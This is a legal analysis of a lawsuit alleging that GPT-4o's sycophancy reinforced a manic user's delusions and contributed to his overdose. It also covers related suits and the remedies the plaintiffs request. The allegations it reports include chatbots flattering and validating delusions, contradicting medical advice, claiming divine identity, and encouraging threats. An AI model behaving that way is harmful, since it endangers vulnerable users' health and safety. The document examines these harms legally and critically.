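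*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT fairly neutrally, and a small group accounted for much of the emotional use, so an average across all users would reveal little about someone like Lines. But the study concentrated on voice conversations, and the exchanges his lawyers quote appear to be typed. It also measured emotional cues rather than illness.

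In the companion study, a randomized trial titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, the same length of time as March 1 to March 28. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end of the trial.

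That sounds like Lines, but the trial didn't randomly assign how long people chatted, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, while Lines allegedly spent hours. The trial also didn't measure mania, delusions or suicidal thoughts.

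Fang and colleagues found that, among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those using the expressive voice reported less loneliness and emotional dependence than those using text. They concluded that a more human-like design doesn't necessarily lead to worse outcomes. This could help OpenAI because it weakens the allegation that GPT-4o's human-like style was itself harmful, but it has little bearing on sycophancy toward a man with delusions.

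Psychiatric studies examine the right illness but have weaker designs. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used health records from one American institution. It found documented cases of AI use worsening psychosis in 0.013 percent of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700. Many of the cases followed the release of GPT-4o, but the researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. They say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of how many users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania, but this means little because OpenAI's estimates include people who were ill for any reason, while the study counts only patients whose records link their worsening psychosis to AI use. The true rate among patients could be much higher, because doctors rarely record chatbot use unless they ask about it.

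The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who went to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. His case strikingly resembles Lines's, but it also illustrates the difficulty of proving causation, because a substance had set off the man's mania.

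In another case, the illness may have driven the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks of treatment he had improved only a little, and he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have hindered his treatment, or he may have turned to it because the treatment wasn't working.

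Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a vulnerable user's habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts, contributing to delusional thinking. They call it provisional. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* proposes a similar feedback loop based on a numbered list of cases. But Case 21 is an expert commentary about people at risk in general and Case 22 is a review of other research, so a lawyer would be wrong to cite the number of cases as the number of patients.

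Lawyers in drug and chemical cases often use injury rates in groups to argue about what caused one person's injury. If exposed people suffer an injury *R* times as often as similar unexposed people, the exposure caused roughly (*R* − 1)/*R* of the injuries among the exposed. That share is more than half only if *R* is above 2, so an expert needs an *R* above 2 to say that the exposure more likely than not caused the injury in a typical case. None of these studies gives an *R* for suicide attempts among manic people who used a sycophantic chatbot, so Lines's expert will have to use the research to show that the mechanism is plausible, then use the log and the medical records to show that it affected him.

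### Taking the victim as found

Under an old rule, a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed. If a careless driver bumps a man with brittle bones, the driver pays for the fractures, though most people would only have been bruised. Likewise, if a defect in GPT-4o injured Lines, his bipolar disorder doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying for the full injury.

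The rule applies to the extent of the harm, so it doesn't help Lines prove a defect, and OpenAI can still compare him to someone with an allergy on that question. It also doesn't make OpenAI responsible for the disorder itself, because California juries may award compensation for making an existing condition worse but not for the condition as it already was. Lines couldn't recover for the flight in February, for example, or for treatment he would have needed anyway. He could recover for whatever GPT-4o added to the March episode and, if he proves the second link, for the overdose and its consequences.

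Separating those harms will be difficult. Jurors can put a dollar value on a hospital stay more easily than they can decide how much of a month of mania was caused by the disease and how much by the chatbot. This is another reason for Lines to concentrate on the overdose, since on causation jurors would only have to decide whether it would have happened without the defect.

### Suicide as an intervening act

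OpenAI may argue that even if GPT-4o contributed to the crisis, Lines's decision to overdose broke the causal chain. Courts used to accept this argument readily because they regarded suicide as a free and deliberate act.

The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which the family of a man who had killed himself alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him. The appeal court held that people who intentionally cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if they didn't intend a death. The court described a narrower rule for negligence, under which defendants aren't liable if the victim understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, but can be if their negligence caused a mental condition that left him unable to resist the impulse.

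Lines doesn't allege that OpenAI wanted to distress him, so OpenAI will ask for the narrower rule. *Tate* wasn't a product case, so Judge Schulman would have to decide how far its reasoning applies to strict liability. Lines has good evidence even under the narrower rule. He was manic, had slept little and believed he was talking to God. He asked to be reintegrated later, which suggests that he may not have understood that death is permanent.

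But this evidence could also weaken the first link. The sicker Lines was, the less his act looks like a free choice, but the more OpenAI can attribute to an illness that it didn't cause. To satisfy both requirements, he has to show that he still had some control on March 1 and had lost it by March 28, and that GPT-4o contributed to the loss. The best evidence of that is that he repeatedly had doubts, which were gradually overcome.

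Lines can also argue that a foreseeable act doesn't break the chain of causation when it is the danger a safeguard should have prevented. For example, a psychiatric hospital with a broken window lock can't defend itself by pointing out that the patient chose to climb out. This argument works well for a missing crisis response, since that feature exists to prevent suicide, but less well for sycophancy, which is dangerous for many other reasons.

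### Misuse and shared fault

OpenAI has already defended a similar case, the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide. In its answer on November 25, 2025, it argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

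OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It will probably respond to Lines the same way. If his log also contains dozens of suggestions to get help, they would affect causation as well as the jury's opinion of the design. OpenAI could argue that someone who had ignored thirty such suggestions would have ignored another on March 28. Lines could reply that such advice has little effect when the same chatbot is also claiming to be Jesus.

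One of Lines's advantages over the Raines is that he reports no suicidal thoughts before March 2025. If his medical records contradict this, his case will be much weaker.

OpenAI also blamed Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' repost of an NBC News story. It cited terms of service that require parental consent for minors and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. It blamed his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress.

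The age rule doesn't apply to Lines, who is an adult. The ban on self-harm may technically apply to his last conversation, but it would be a poor defense because only unforeseeable misuse can defeat a strict-liability claim. In late 2024, OpenAI was running classifiers on ChatGPT conversations to detect emotional vulnerability and dependence, as Phang and colleagues describe, so it can hardly claim that such use was unforeseeable. A seller also can't use a contract to escape strict liability to an injured consumer. The California Supreme Court rejected a car dealer's attempt to do so in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964).

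Comparative fault is a more realistic defense, because it lets a jury reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of responsibility. The California Supreme Court extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver died after his car door opened in a crash. General Motors argued that he had been drinking and hadn't used his seat belt or locked the door. OpenAI could point out that Lines kept using GPT-4o after he suspected it of manipulating him. It could also blame him for any failure to take his medication or call his doctor. Jurors may be reluctant to hold a manic man responsible for poor judgment, especially if they have just found the chatbot defective for encouraging it.

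OpenAI could also try to assign part of the fault to others, such as a clinician who missed the February episode. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering when several parties are at fault. Nothing Lines says supports blaming his doctors, but his medical records might.

As a hypothetical example of how these rules would combine, suppose jurors value Lines's distress during the whole episode at $400,000 and the harm from the overdose at $1.6 million. They decide that without GPT-4o, half of the distress would still have happened but the overdose would not. His damages would be $200,000 for the distress plus $1.6 million for the overdose, or $1.8 million. If they also find him 25 percent responsible, he would receive $1.35 million. If they decide instead that he would have overdosed anyway, he would receive $150,000 after the same 25 percent reduction.

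### Blaming an autonomous AI

California has also ruled out the defense that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", at least for the future. Section 1714.46(b) of the Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used the AI from making that argument. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, so a claim like Lines's is close to what she had in mind.

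His lawyers devote three paragraphs to the section, but it will probably do little for the first count. OpenAI can't argue that it is blameless because GPT-4o took on the role of Jesus by itself, but it can still argue that bipolar disorder caused the overdose, since the alleged cause would then be an illness rather than the AI. Subsection (c), reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence it would affect. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

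The harder cases will involve behavior that emerged from training. If OpenAI says that nobody could have predicted GPT-4o's replies to a manic user, the court will have to decide whether that is permitted evidence about foreseeability or a forbidden claim that the AI acted autonomously. This matters more for the negligence counts, where Lines must prove that OpenAI was careless. Under strict liability, OpenAI is responsible for a defective design whether or not it expected the defect.

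Section 1714.46 may not apply to Lines's case. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, nine months after the overdose and six months before he sued. California presumes that a new law doesn't apply to past events unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and the legislature included no such statement in the section's rules on defenses. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to apply new limits on damages to injuries that had happened before voters approved the limits. OpenAI can argue that applying the new section to Lines would likewise change the legal consequences of what it did in 2025.

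Lines can respond that the section governs what a defendant may "assert" in court, and that OpenAI will be asserting its defenses after the law took effect. Courts apply new rules of trial procedure to older disputes. But a rule that removes a complete defense affects who wins, so OpenAI has the stronger argument if the defense existed in 2025.

The defense that an AI acted autonomously may not have existed before the new section. According to another California Legislature analysis, no earlier statute addressed it, which left the matter to judges. A carmaker has never been able to avoid strict liability by arguing that the brakes failed by themselves, and a judge could treat a chatbot the same way even without the new section.

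## How the claim reaches a ruling and whom it would bind

Lines's suit is probably part of the coordinated proceeding before Judge Schulman, though public reports don't confirm this. The judge will probably decide for dozens of plaintiffs whether ChatGPT is a product and whether the First Amendment protects its replies. A jury would consider causation for Lines alone.

### How eight lawsuits became 33

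On November 14, 2025, Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Lanier Law Firm asked California's Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. The first two groups had filed seven of them on November 6, and the Raine family had filed the other in August. Five of the eight suits concerned deaths.

The lawyers' petition, which accompanies the February 2026 order from San Francisco Superior Court, lists the questions they thought the cases shared: whether GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous because OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and safeguards, whether OpenAI failed to warn people about hazards it knew of, and whether it built features to make users psychologically dependent. Those features are the ones Lines complains of, plus the chatbot's availability at any hour.

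Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it in an order dated February 3. OpenAI supported coordination, presumably because one favorable ruling could end the same claim in every case. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports a finding that the cases share questions of law and fact, but Murphy didn't list any, so the petition is the best guide to them. He also put challenges to the complaints on hold until a permanent judge took over. The delay hurt the Raines most because their case was the oldest.

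Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases after the hearing, but the order lists 12. The extra case is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which was on a spreadsheet that the lawyers emailed to the court. Murphy left it out of the order because he had no information that anyone had given proper notice.

The proceeding has grown quickly since then. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits at a hearing on July 24, where the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted 50 or more. Some of the suits also name Microsoft, which Lines didn't sue. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reported that in August Judge Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison and a six-member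 steering committee, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. By December 1 he had 33 cases.

Lines sued five months after Murphy's order, so his case wasn't among the original twelve. He filed in the same courthouse, but a later case joins the proceeding only if someone asks the coordinating judge to add it, and the other parties can object. When Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October, it described them only as "anticipated to join" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). About six weeks later, the San Francisco Focal counted one of them, over the death of a Lebanese teenager, among the 33. Lines has the same lawyers and makes nearly the same claims, so his case has probably joined too. If it hasn't, another San Francisco judge could hear it without being bound by Schulman's decisions.

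According to the petition, all eight original cases concerned harm in or after April 2025 and involved the same version of GPT-4o. Lines overdosed in March, a difference that could matter later but wouldn't keep his case out of the coordinated proceeding. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), an appeal court held that a judge had been wrong to refuse to coordinate some 600 breast-implant cases, even though they involved different manufacturers and designs. But evidence about the late-April update would do little to help his claim. The Raine case should help him more, because Adam Raine died on April 11, before that update.

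### From demurrer to verdict

OpenAI can first try to end the design claim with a demurrer, which the judge decides by assuming that the alleged facts are true. The families' lawyers expected OpenAI to demur on the same grounds in every case, probably including free speech. In large proceedings, judges often have the plaintiffs file a single master complaint so that the judge can rule once, as Judge Kuhl did in the social media cases. A master complaint would spare Lines some of the mistakes in his own complaint. But the lead lawyers would choose its wording, and they might emphasize the dangers to teenagers over those to an adult with mania.

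A demurrer is poorly suited to separating good design theories from bad ones. In California it must defeat an entire count, and Lines has put all the alleged defects into the first count. If the missing cut-off is enough to support that count, the whole count survives, including the sycophancy allegations. OpenAI would then have to file a separate motion to strike those allegations or wait until the judge decides how to instruct the jury.

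Judge Schulman could also postpone the product question. In the Uber case, a San Diego Superior Court judge treated the allegation that the app was a product as a fact she had to accept at that stage, and left the plaintiffs to support it with evidence later. Schulman might prefer this approach because nobody outside OpenAI yet knows much about how GPT-4o's training, memory and classifiers work together. It would also let the strict-liability counts proceed while the lawyers collect OpenAI's documents.

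Once they have that evidence, OpenAI can ask for summary judgment, arguing that it leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Getting there will take a long time. For the first eight cases alone, the families' lawyers estimated that they would need to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and review terabytes of data. They called challenges to the experts "virtually inevitable". California judges can exclude expert testimony that rests on speculation. These challenges may be the most dangerous stage for Lines, because if Schulman excluded the testimony of the psychiatrist who links GPT-4o to the overdose, Lines would probably lose the first count even if ChatGPT is a product.

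The cases that survive won't all go to trial together. Judges usually begin with a few test trials, known as bellwethers, to show both sides how juries react to the evidence. K.G.M.'s trial was the first bellwether in the social media proceeding. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but it strongly affects what the other cases are worth in a settlement.

Lines would be an unusual choice for a test trial. He survived, so he can testify about what he believed and what he might have done if GPT-4o had answered differently, which no one can do for Adam Raine. But he was an adult who had been manic before the exchanges he complains of. The plaintiffs' lawyers would probably rather start with a child who had no such history, and OpenAI might want Lines's case tried early for the same reasons.

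Judge Schulman doesn't appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the design claim is valid. Swift reported that the litigation could last for years. In the social media cases, Judge Kuhl ruled on the demurrer in October 2023, and the first verdict came 29 months later. If Schulman ruled on a demurrer in early 2027 and the ChatGPT cases moved at the same pace, their first verdict would come in mid-2029.

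Arbitration could take Lines out of court. OpenAI's consumer terms require it for most disputes unless the user opts out, and an arbitrator's decision would set no precedent. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have asked for arbitration in the coordinated cases, and it may have waited too long in the older ones. In *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024), the California Supreme Court made it easier for a company to lose its right to arbitrate by litigating first.

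### Getting an answer from a higher court

A party normally can't appeal until a case is over. If Schulman dismissed the strict-liability counts and kept the negligence counts, Lines might have to finish a trial on negligence before he could appeal the dismissal. If OpenAI lost the demurrer, it too might have to wait until after a trial to appeal.

Either side can try to avoid the wait by asking the appeal court for a writ, an order correcting the trial judge before the case ends. It can refuse without giving reasons, and usually does. A California statute allows Schulman to state in his ruling that the product question is important to the outcome and that there are substantial grounds for disagreement about it, which could improve the odds of getting a writ.

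This has happened in another large San Francisco proceeding. About 24,000 people who had taken an HIV drug sued its maker, Gilead, and the trial judge denied the company summary judgment. Gilead asked for a writ, and the First Appellate District published an opinion in January 2024, before any trial. Murphy designated the same appellate district to review the ChatGPT cases. An early opinion isn't always final, though. The California Supreme Court agreed in May 2024 to review the Gilead decision.

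### Whom each decision binds

| Decision | Whom it binds | Influence on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Schulman's ruling on a shared legal question | The parties in the coordinated cases it covers | Other judges may find it persuasive |
| A verdict in a test trial | The parties to that trial | It affects settlement offers |
| A published opinion of the California Court of Appeal | All California trial courts | Federal judges applying California law usually follow it |
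| A decision of the California Supreme Court on California law | All California courts, and federal courts applying that law | Courts in other states may follow it |
| A ruling by a federal trial judge | The parties to that case | Other judges may find it persuasive |
| A settlement | The people who sign it | It creates no precedent |

California lawyers generally can't cite an unpublished appellate opinion as authority. Even a published opinion loses its binding force while the California Supreme Court reviews it, unless that court orders otherwise. No California decision would control the suits that attorneys general have brought in nine other states, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

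Whether ChatGPT is a product under California tort law is a question of state law, so the California Supreme Court would have the last word on it. On the First Amendment question, if the state's courts ruled on whether the Constitution protects the chatbot's replies, the losing side could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and that court's ruling would apply nationwide.

A verdict can sometimes bind OpenAI more than it binds the families. If another plaintiff lost at trial, Lines could still pursue his claim, because he had no chance to present his own evidence there. But if a jury found GPT-4o defective and OpenAI exhausted its appeals, later plaintiffs could argue that the company has had its chance to dispute the point and shouldn't get another. Judges can refuse if holding OpenAI to the earlier verdict would be unfair, for instance because other juries have disagreed. They would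 also need to know which defect the jury had found. A general finding that GPT-4o was badly designed could refer to its memory, its flattery or its lack of a cut-off, and perhaps to a version that Lines never used.

### Settling without an answer

The Character.AI cases show that a major dispute can end without resolving the legal questions. When Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center asked for coordination in November 2025, they had six cases pending against Character Technologies in federal courts, and no chatbot injury case of this kind had gone to trial. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

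Garcia settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or a higher court could review Judge Conway's ruling that it could be a product. The settlement didn't erase that May 2025 ruling, so lawyers can still cite it, but it remains only one trial judge's opinion.

OpenAI could do the same selectively, settling with the families of teenagers, whose cases would be most likely to anger a jury, and taking weaker cases to trial in the hope of a favorable appellate opinion. Coordination would make negotiations easier, as pointed out in the petition, but this isn't a class action, so Lines could refuse an offer that others accept. His lawyers want to change the law, but the decision to settle is his, and he may reasonably accept an offer rather than face several years of questions about the worst month of his life.

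### The federal case over the Soelberg killing

A federal court could answer some of these questions first. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Both estates allege that for months GPT-4o reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. First County Bank sued on behalf of Adams's estate in San Francisco Superior Court, and Murphy included that suit in the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on December 29, 2025.

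OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case. MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a federal court should step aside when a state case is "substantially similar", even if the state case won't resolve every issue. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal, he found that none of the relevant factors favored OpenAI and wrote that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on when federal courts must defer.

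Seeborg's reasons are also relevant to Lines's case. As Courthouse News reported, he thought GPT-4o might have caused Soelberg's suicide but not Adams's death, or the reverse. He added that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other, which would affect the claims about warnings. If the answers can differ for two deaths that followed the same conversations, they can certainly differ between Lines and a plaintiff who talked to another version of the model. Of the two Soelberg cases, the federal one is closer to Lines's because it concerns delusions followed by self-harm.

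Seeborg could move faster than Schulman because he doesn't have to organize 33 sets of plaintiffs. But OpenAI's first motion was only about which court should hear the case. The latest story listed on Law360's case page, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, is about the April 13 decision on that motion. Seeborg may also have to decide whether Connecticut law applies, since both deaths happened there. A ruling under Connecticut law would be much less useful to Schulman in interpreting California's definition of a product.

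If California law applies, Seeborg has to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule. He could conclude that ChatGPT is a product a few months before Schulman concludes that it's a service, and neither ruling would bind the other judge. OpenAI would then face strict liability for Soelberg's death in federal court, while Schulman dismissed the same claim over Adams's death in state court. More conflicts are possible, because families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco's federal court in April, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families also call ChatGPT dangerously defective.

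The federal case could also help resolve the conflict. Seeborg can't ask the California Supreme Court for its view, but the Ninth Circuit can if the case reaches it on appeal. The state court could decline to answer. If it did answer, every judge applying California law would have to follow its answer. Lines isn't a party to the federal case, but that answer might determine whether ChatGPT counts as a product in his own.

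## What a ruling would mean for chatbot makers

A ruling on the design-defect claim would affect other chatbot makers even where it didn't bind them, because many of them also store details about users, train on ratings and update their models every few months. The effect would depend on whether courts applied strict liability, allowed only negligence claims, or rejected the claim on free-speech or causation grounds. Almost all published commentary concerns the ChatGPT cases as a group, and much of it predates Lines's suit.

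### If strict liability applies

OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of a disputed feature outweigh its risks, so a chatbot maker would need evidence about individual features as well as a safety score for the whole model. If it never compared versions of a feature, it would have little evidence to show a jury. Before releasing an update, it could run the same conversations with memory on and off, or train two versions that give user ratings different weights, and record how often each version endorsed a delusion.

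David Kerschner, Jason Ross and Brendan Gibbons, defense lawyers at Arnold & Porter, expect these claims to depend on evidence about feasible alternative designs. They advise companies to record their reasons for each safety decision, because an internal document without context can anger a jury more than the decision did. Ford had this problem in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about the Pinto's fuel tank. After hearing that managers had put off cheap fixes to save money, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An honest record of a trade-off may therefore help a chatbot maker on the risk-benefit test while increasing its risk of punitive damages.

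Strict liability would also make it risky to keep offering an old model after releasing a safer one. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, yet it let paying users choose GPT-4o until February 2026. Anyone injured by GPT-4o during those months could cite GPT-5 as the safer alternative design, and OpenAI could hardly argue that a model it already offered was infeasible.

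Warnings would help makers less, because a design can be defective even if the maker warned about it. Arnold & Porter suggests showing warnings at moments of heightened risk and repeating them in long sessions. Such warnings would do more good than small print, but the software would have to recognize the risky moments.

Whether a chatbot is a product could also determine which insurer pays. A general liability policy usually covers bodily injuries that a product causes by accident. A technology company's professional policy covers mistakes in its services and often excludes bodily injury. If courts ruled that chatbots are products, general liability insurers might exclude them or demand test results before offering cover. California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a maker would pay those itself.

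The cost could still be modest for the largest companies. If 100 people a year each won $5 million from OpenAI, the company would pay $500 million a year, or about 63 cents for each of 800 million users.

Companies that supply models to other businesses would also have reason to worry. Rinkerman notes that in *Garcia*, Judge Conway let product-liability claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Such a supplier might require every app maker that uses its model to run safety tests or agree to cover the supplier's legal costs.

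### If only negligence survives

Jurors would then ask what a careful company would have done at the time. They would hear less about later improvements, and OpenAI wouldn't have to justify its design. Industry practice would matter more, so makers would have a reason to agree on common tests for sycophancy and delusions. Passing those tests would be evidence of care but not proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

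Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains why strict liability usually gives a company more reason to sell less of a risky product. The company must pay even for accidents that happen despite its care, which it doesn't have to do under negligence. California's rule for design defects lies between the two, because a design whose benefits outweigh its risks is usually not defective. A ruling would therefore change a chatbot maker's incentives less than the words "strict liability" suggest. The main differences from negligence would be the burden of proof and the use of hindsight.

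Internal records would matter even more in a negligence case, because jurors would judge what managers knew. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to demand safety evaluations, product plans and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. It warns that a paper trail "will make or break a company". Not having looked for problems is a poor defense if a careful company would have looked. National Law Review also calls the argument "We couldn't have known" unwinnable. That seems right for a chatbot released today, but it is too strong for March 2025, when OpenAI had published very little about delusions.

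Release schedules would also come under more scrutiny. A company that cut testing short would want a written answer to each objection its safety staff raised. An executive who overruled the staff could be sued personally, as Altman has been, and insurance policies for directors and officers usually exclude bodily injury.

The $6 million K.G.M. verdict against Meta and YouTube shows that negligence alone can be expensive. The SCOCAblog commentary *The platform is the product* calls the verdict a significant precedent and argues that California should go further and treat platform features as products. But the verdict could also support leaving product law as it is, because courts have less reason to stretch it if injured users can already win on negligence.

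### If the claim fails

A free-speech ruling would help makers most, since it could also defeat negligence claims about a chatbot's replies. Character Technologies wanted such a ruling in *Garcia*, arguing that the relief Megan Garcia sought "would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech" (quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

A ruling that protected the replies but allowed claims about missing cut-offs and crisis routing could also distort what makers spend on safety. They would have a legal reason to improve the software around the model but none to improve the replies themselves, even though honest replies were probably the safeguard most likely to help Lines.

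The reason for the protection would matter too. If it depended on editorial control, a company that deliberately chose a flattering chatbot would have a better defense than one whose chatbot became flattering by accident.

A loss for Lines on causation would resolve much less. Even if a jury decided that his illness would have led to the overdose anyway, a plaintiff with no history of mania could still bring the same claim. Makers would mostly learn how useful complete chat logs and medical records are in court, and might keep logs longer as a result.

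Some plaintiffs could also lose because they weren't physically injured. Arnold & Porter cite *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company in December 2025 because the state's product-liability law requires a physical injury. Lines spent almost two weeks in hospital, so such a rule wouldn't stop him, but it could stop someone whose chatbot caused only a month of delusions.

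### The order Lines wants

Lines also wants an injunction, a court order telling OpenAI to change ChatGPT. At the end of the complaint, Tech Justice Law seek only damages on the first four counts and request the injunction under the unfair-competition claim, which a judge decides without a jury in California. A jury verdict on the first count that GPT-4o is defective therefore wouldn't by itself require OpenAI to change ChatGPT, and the judge could order changes even if Lines lost on the defect. The only money he could recover on the unfair-competition count is his subscription fees, probably about $280 for 14 months at $20 a month.

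**Ending conversations.** OpenAI would have to automatically end any conversation that turned to methods of self-harm or suicide. That would require a classifier that reads whole conversations, a definition of "discussing" a method, and some way to stop people from opening a new chat, such as a temporary lock on the account. The request is oddly narrow for this case, because it wouldn't have affected the exchange that may have mattered most, on March 1, when Lines was writing about God. Paragraph 228 has a broader version covering all "self-harm content", which could include a mother asking how to help her daughter.

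No one knows how to guarantee that users can't get around a chatbot's refusals. A model trained to refuse usually will, but not always, and a filter outside the model can miss unusual wording. A judge would need a standard that OpenAI could meet and an outsider could check, such as fewer than one failure in 10,000 attempts to get around a refusal. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, and their prompts would have to resemble what real people type. Even at one failure in 10,000, if each of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning tried once to get around a refusal, about 120 would succeed.

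OpenAI could add warnings about dependency in a day, but their wording would cause arguments. The First Amendment gives courts the most room to require disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. OpenAI would object to a statement that ChatGPT causes dependency, because its trial with MIT didn't establish that. A notice that some heavy users become emotionally dependent would be easier to defend. Lines also wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT to consumers without safety disclosures, which raises the same problem.

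**Quarterly audits.** An independent monitor could usefully review test results, classifier records and samples of conversations with the names removed, but auditing before each major release would work better than auditing quarterly because the product changes so often. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on March 27, 2025, so a monitor reporting at the end of that month would have had four days to study the version Lines was probably using when he overdosed. The sycophantic April update lasted less than a week and could have started and ended between audits.

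The lawyers' most drastic request, which appears only in paragraph 228, is that OpenAI delete any models, training data and "derivatives" built from conversations with Lines and other vulnerable users without appropriate safeguards. OpenAI would first have to establish whether it had trained on Lines's conversations, since users can opt out. Stored text is easy to delete, but training spreads its influence across a vast set of numbers in the model, and the only dependable way to remove that influence is to train again without the text. If "derivatives" included later models that learned from GPT-4o's output, the order could cover much of what OpenAI sells. To find the other vulnerable users, the company would also have to search its records for signs of mental illness, and those users might object to that search.

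Such an order has some precedent. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' photos. But the Commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving customers about how it used the photos, so the remedy took away what the company had gained from the deception. Deleting models is a poor remedy for Lines's main complaint, which is about what GPT-4o wrote to him.

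Deletion would also destroy evidence, since experts for Lines and the other plaintiffs need to test the 2025 versions of GPT-4o. His lawyers should want OpenAI to preserve those versions until the last case is over. The lawyers' request for auditable records of where future training data comes from is much more sensible.

OpenAI will argue that a court has nothing left to order because the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. California courts generally won't prohibit conduct that has ended unless it is likely to happen again. Lines can point out that OpenAI withdrew the model once before, in August 2025, and then brought it back for paying users. OpenAI also kept the model available to outside developers when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so an order could cover that access. Most of his other requests concern ChatGPT in general. To justify those, he would need evidence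 that the current models are dangerous, and his most recent example from ChatGPT is its refusal to play God.

Another San Francisco judge has already issued a much narrower order against OpenAI. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that GPT-4o had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her, written false clinical reports for him to send to people she knew, and encouraged him to threaten her. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) makes the same two strict-liability claims as Lines's and alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a May 6 hearing and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

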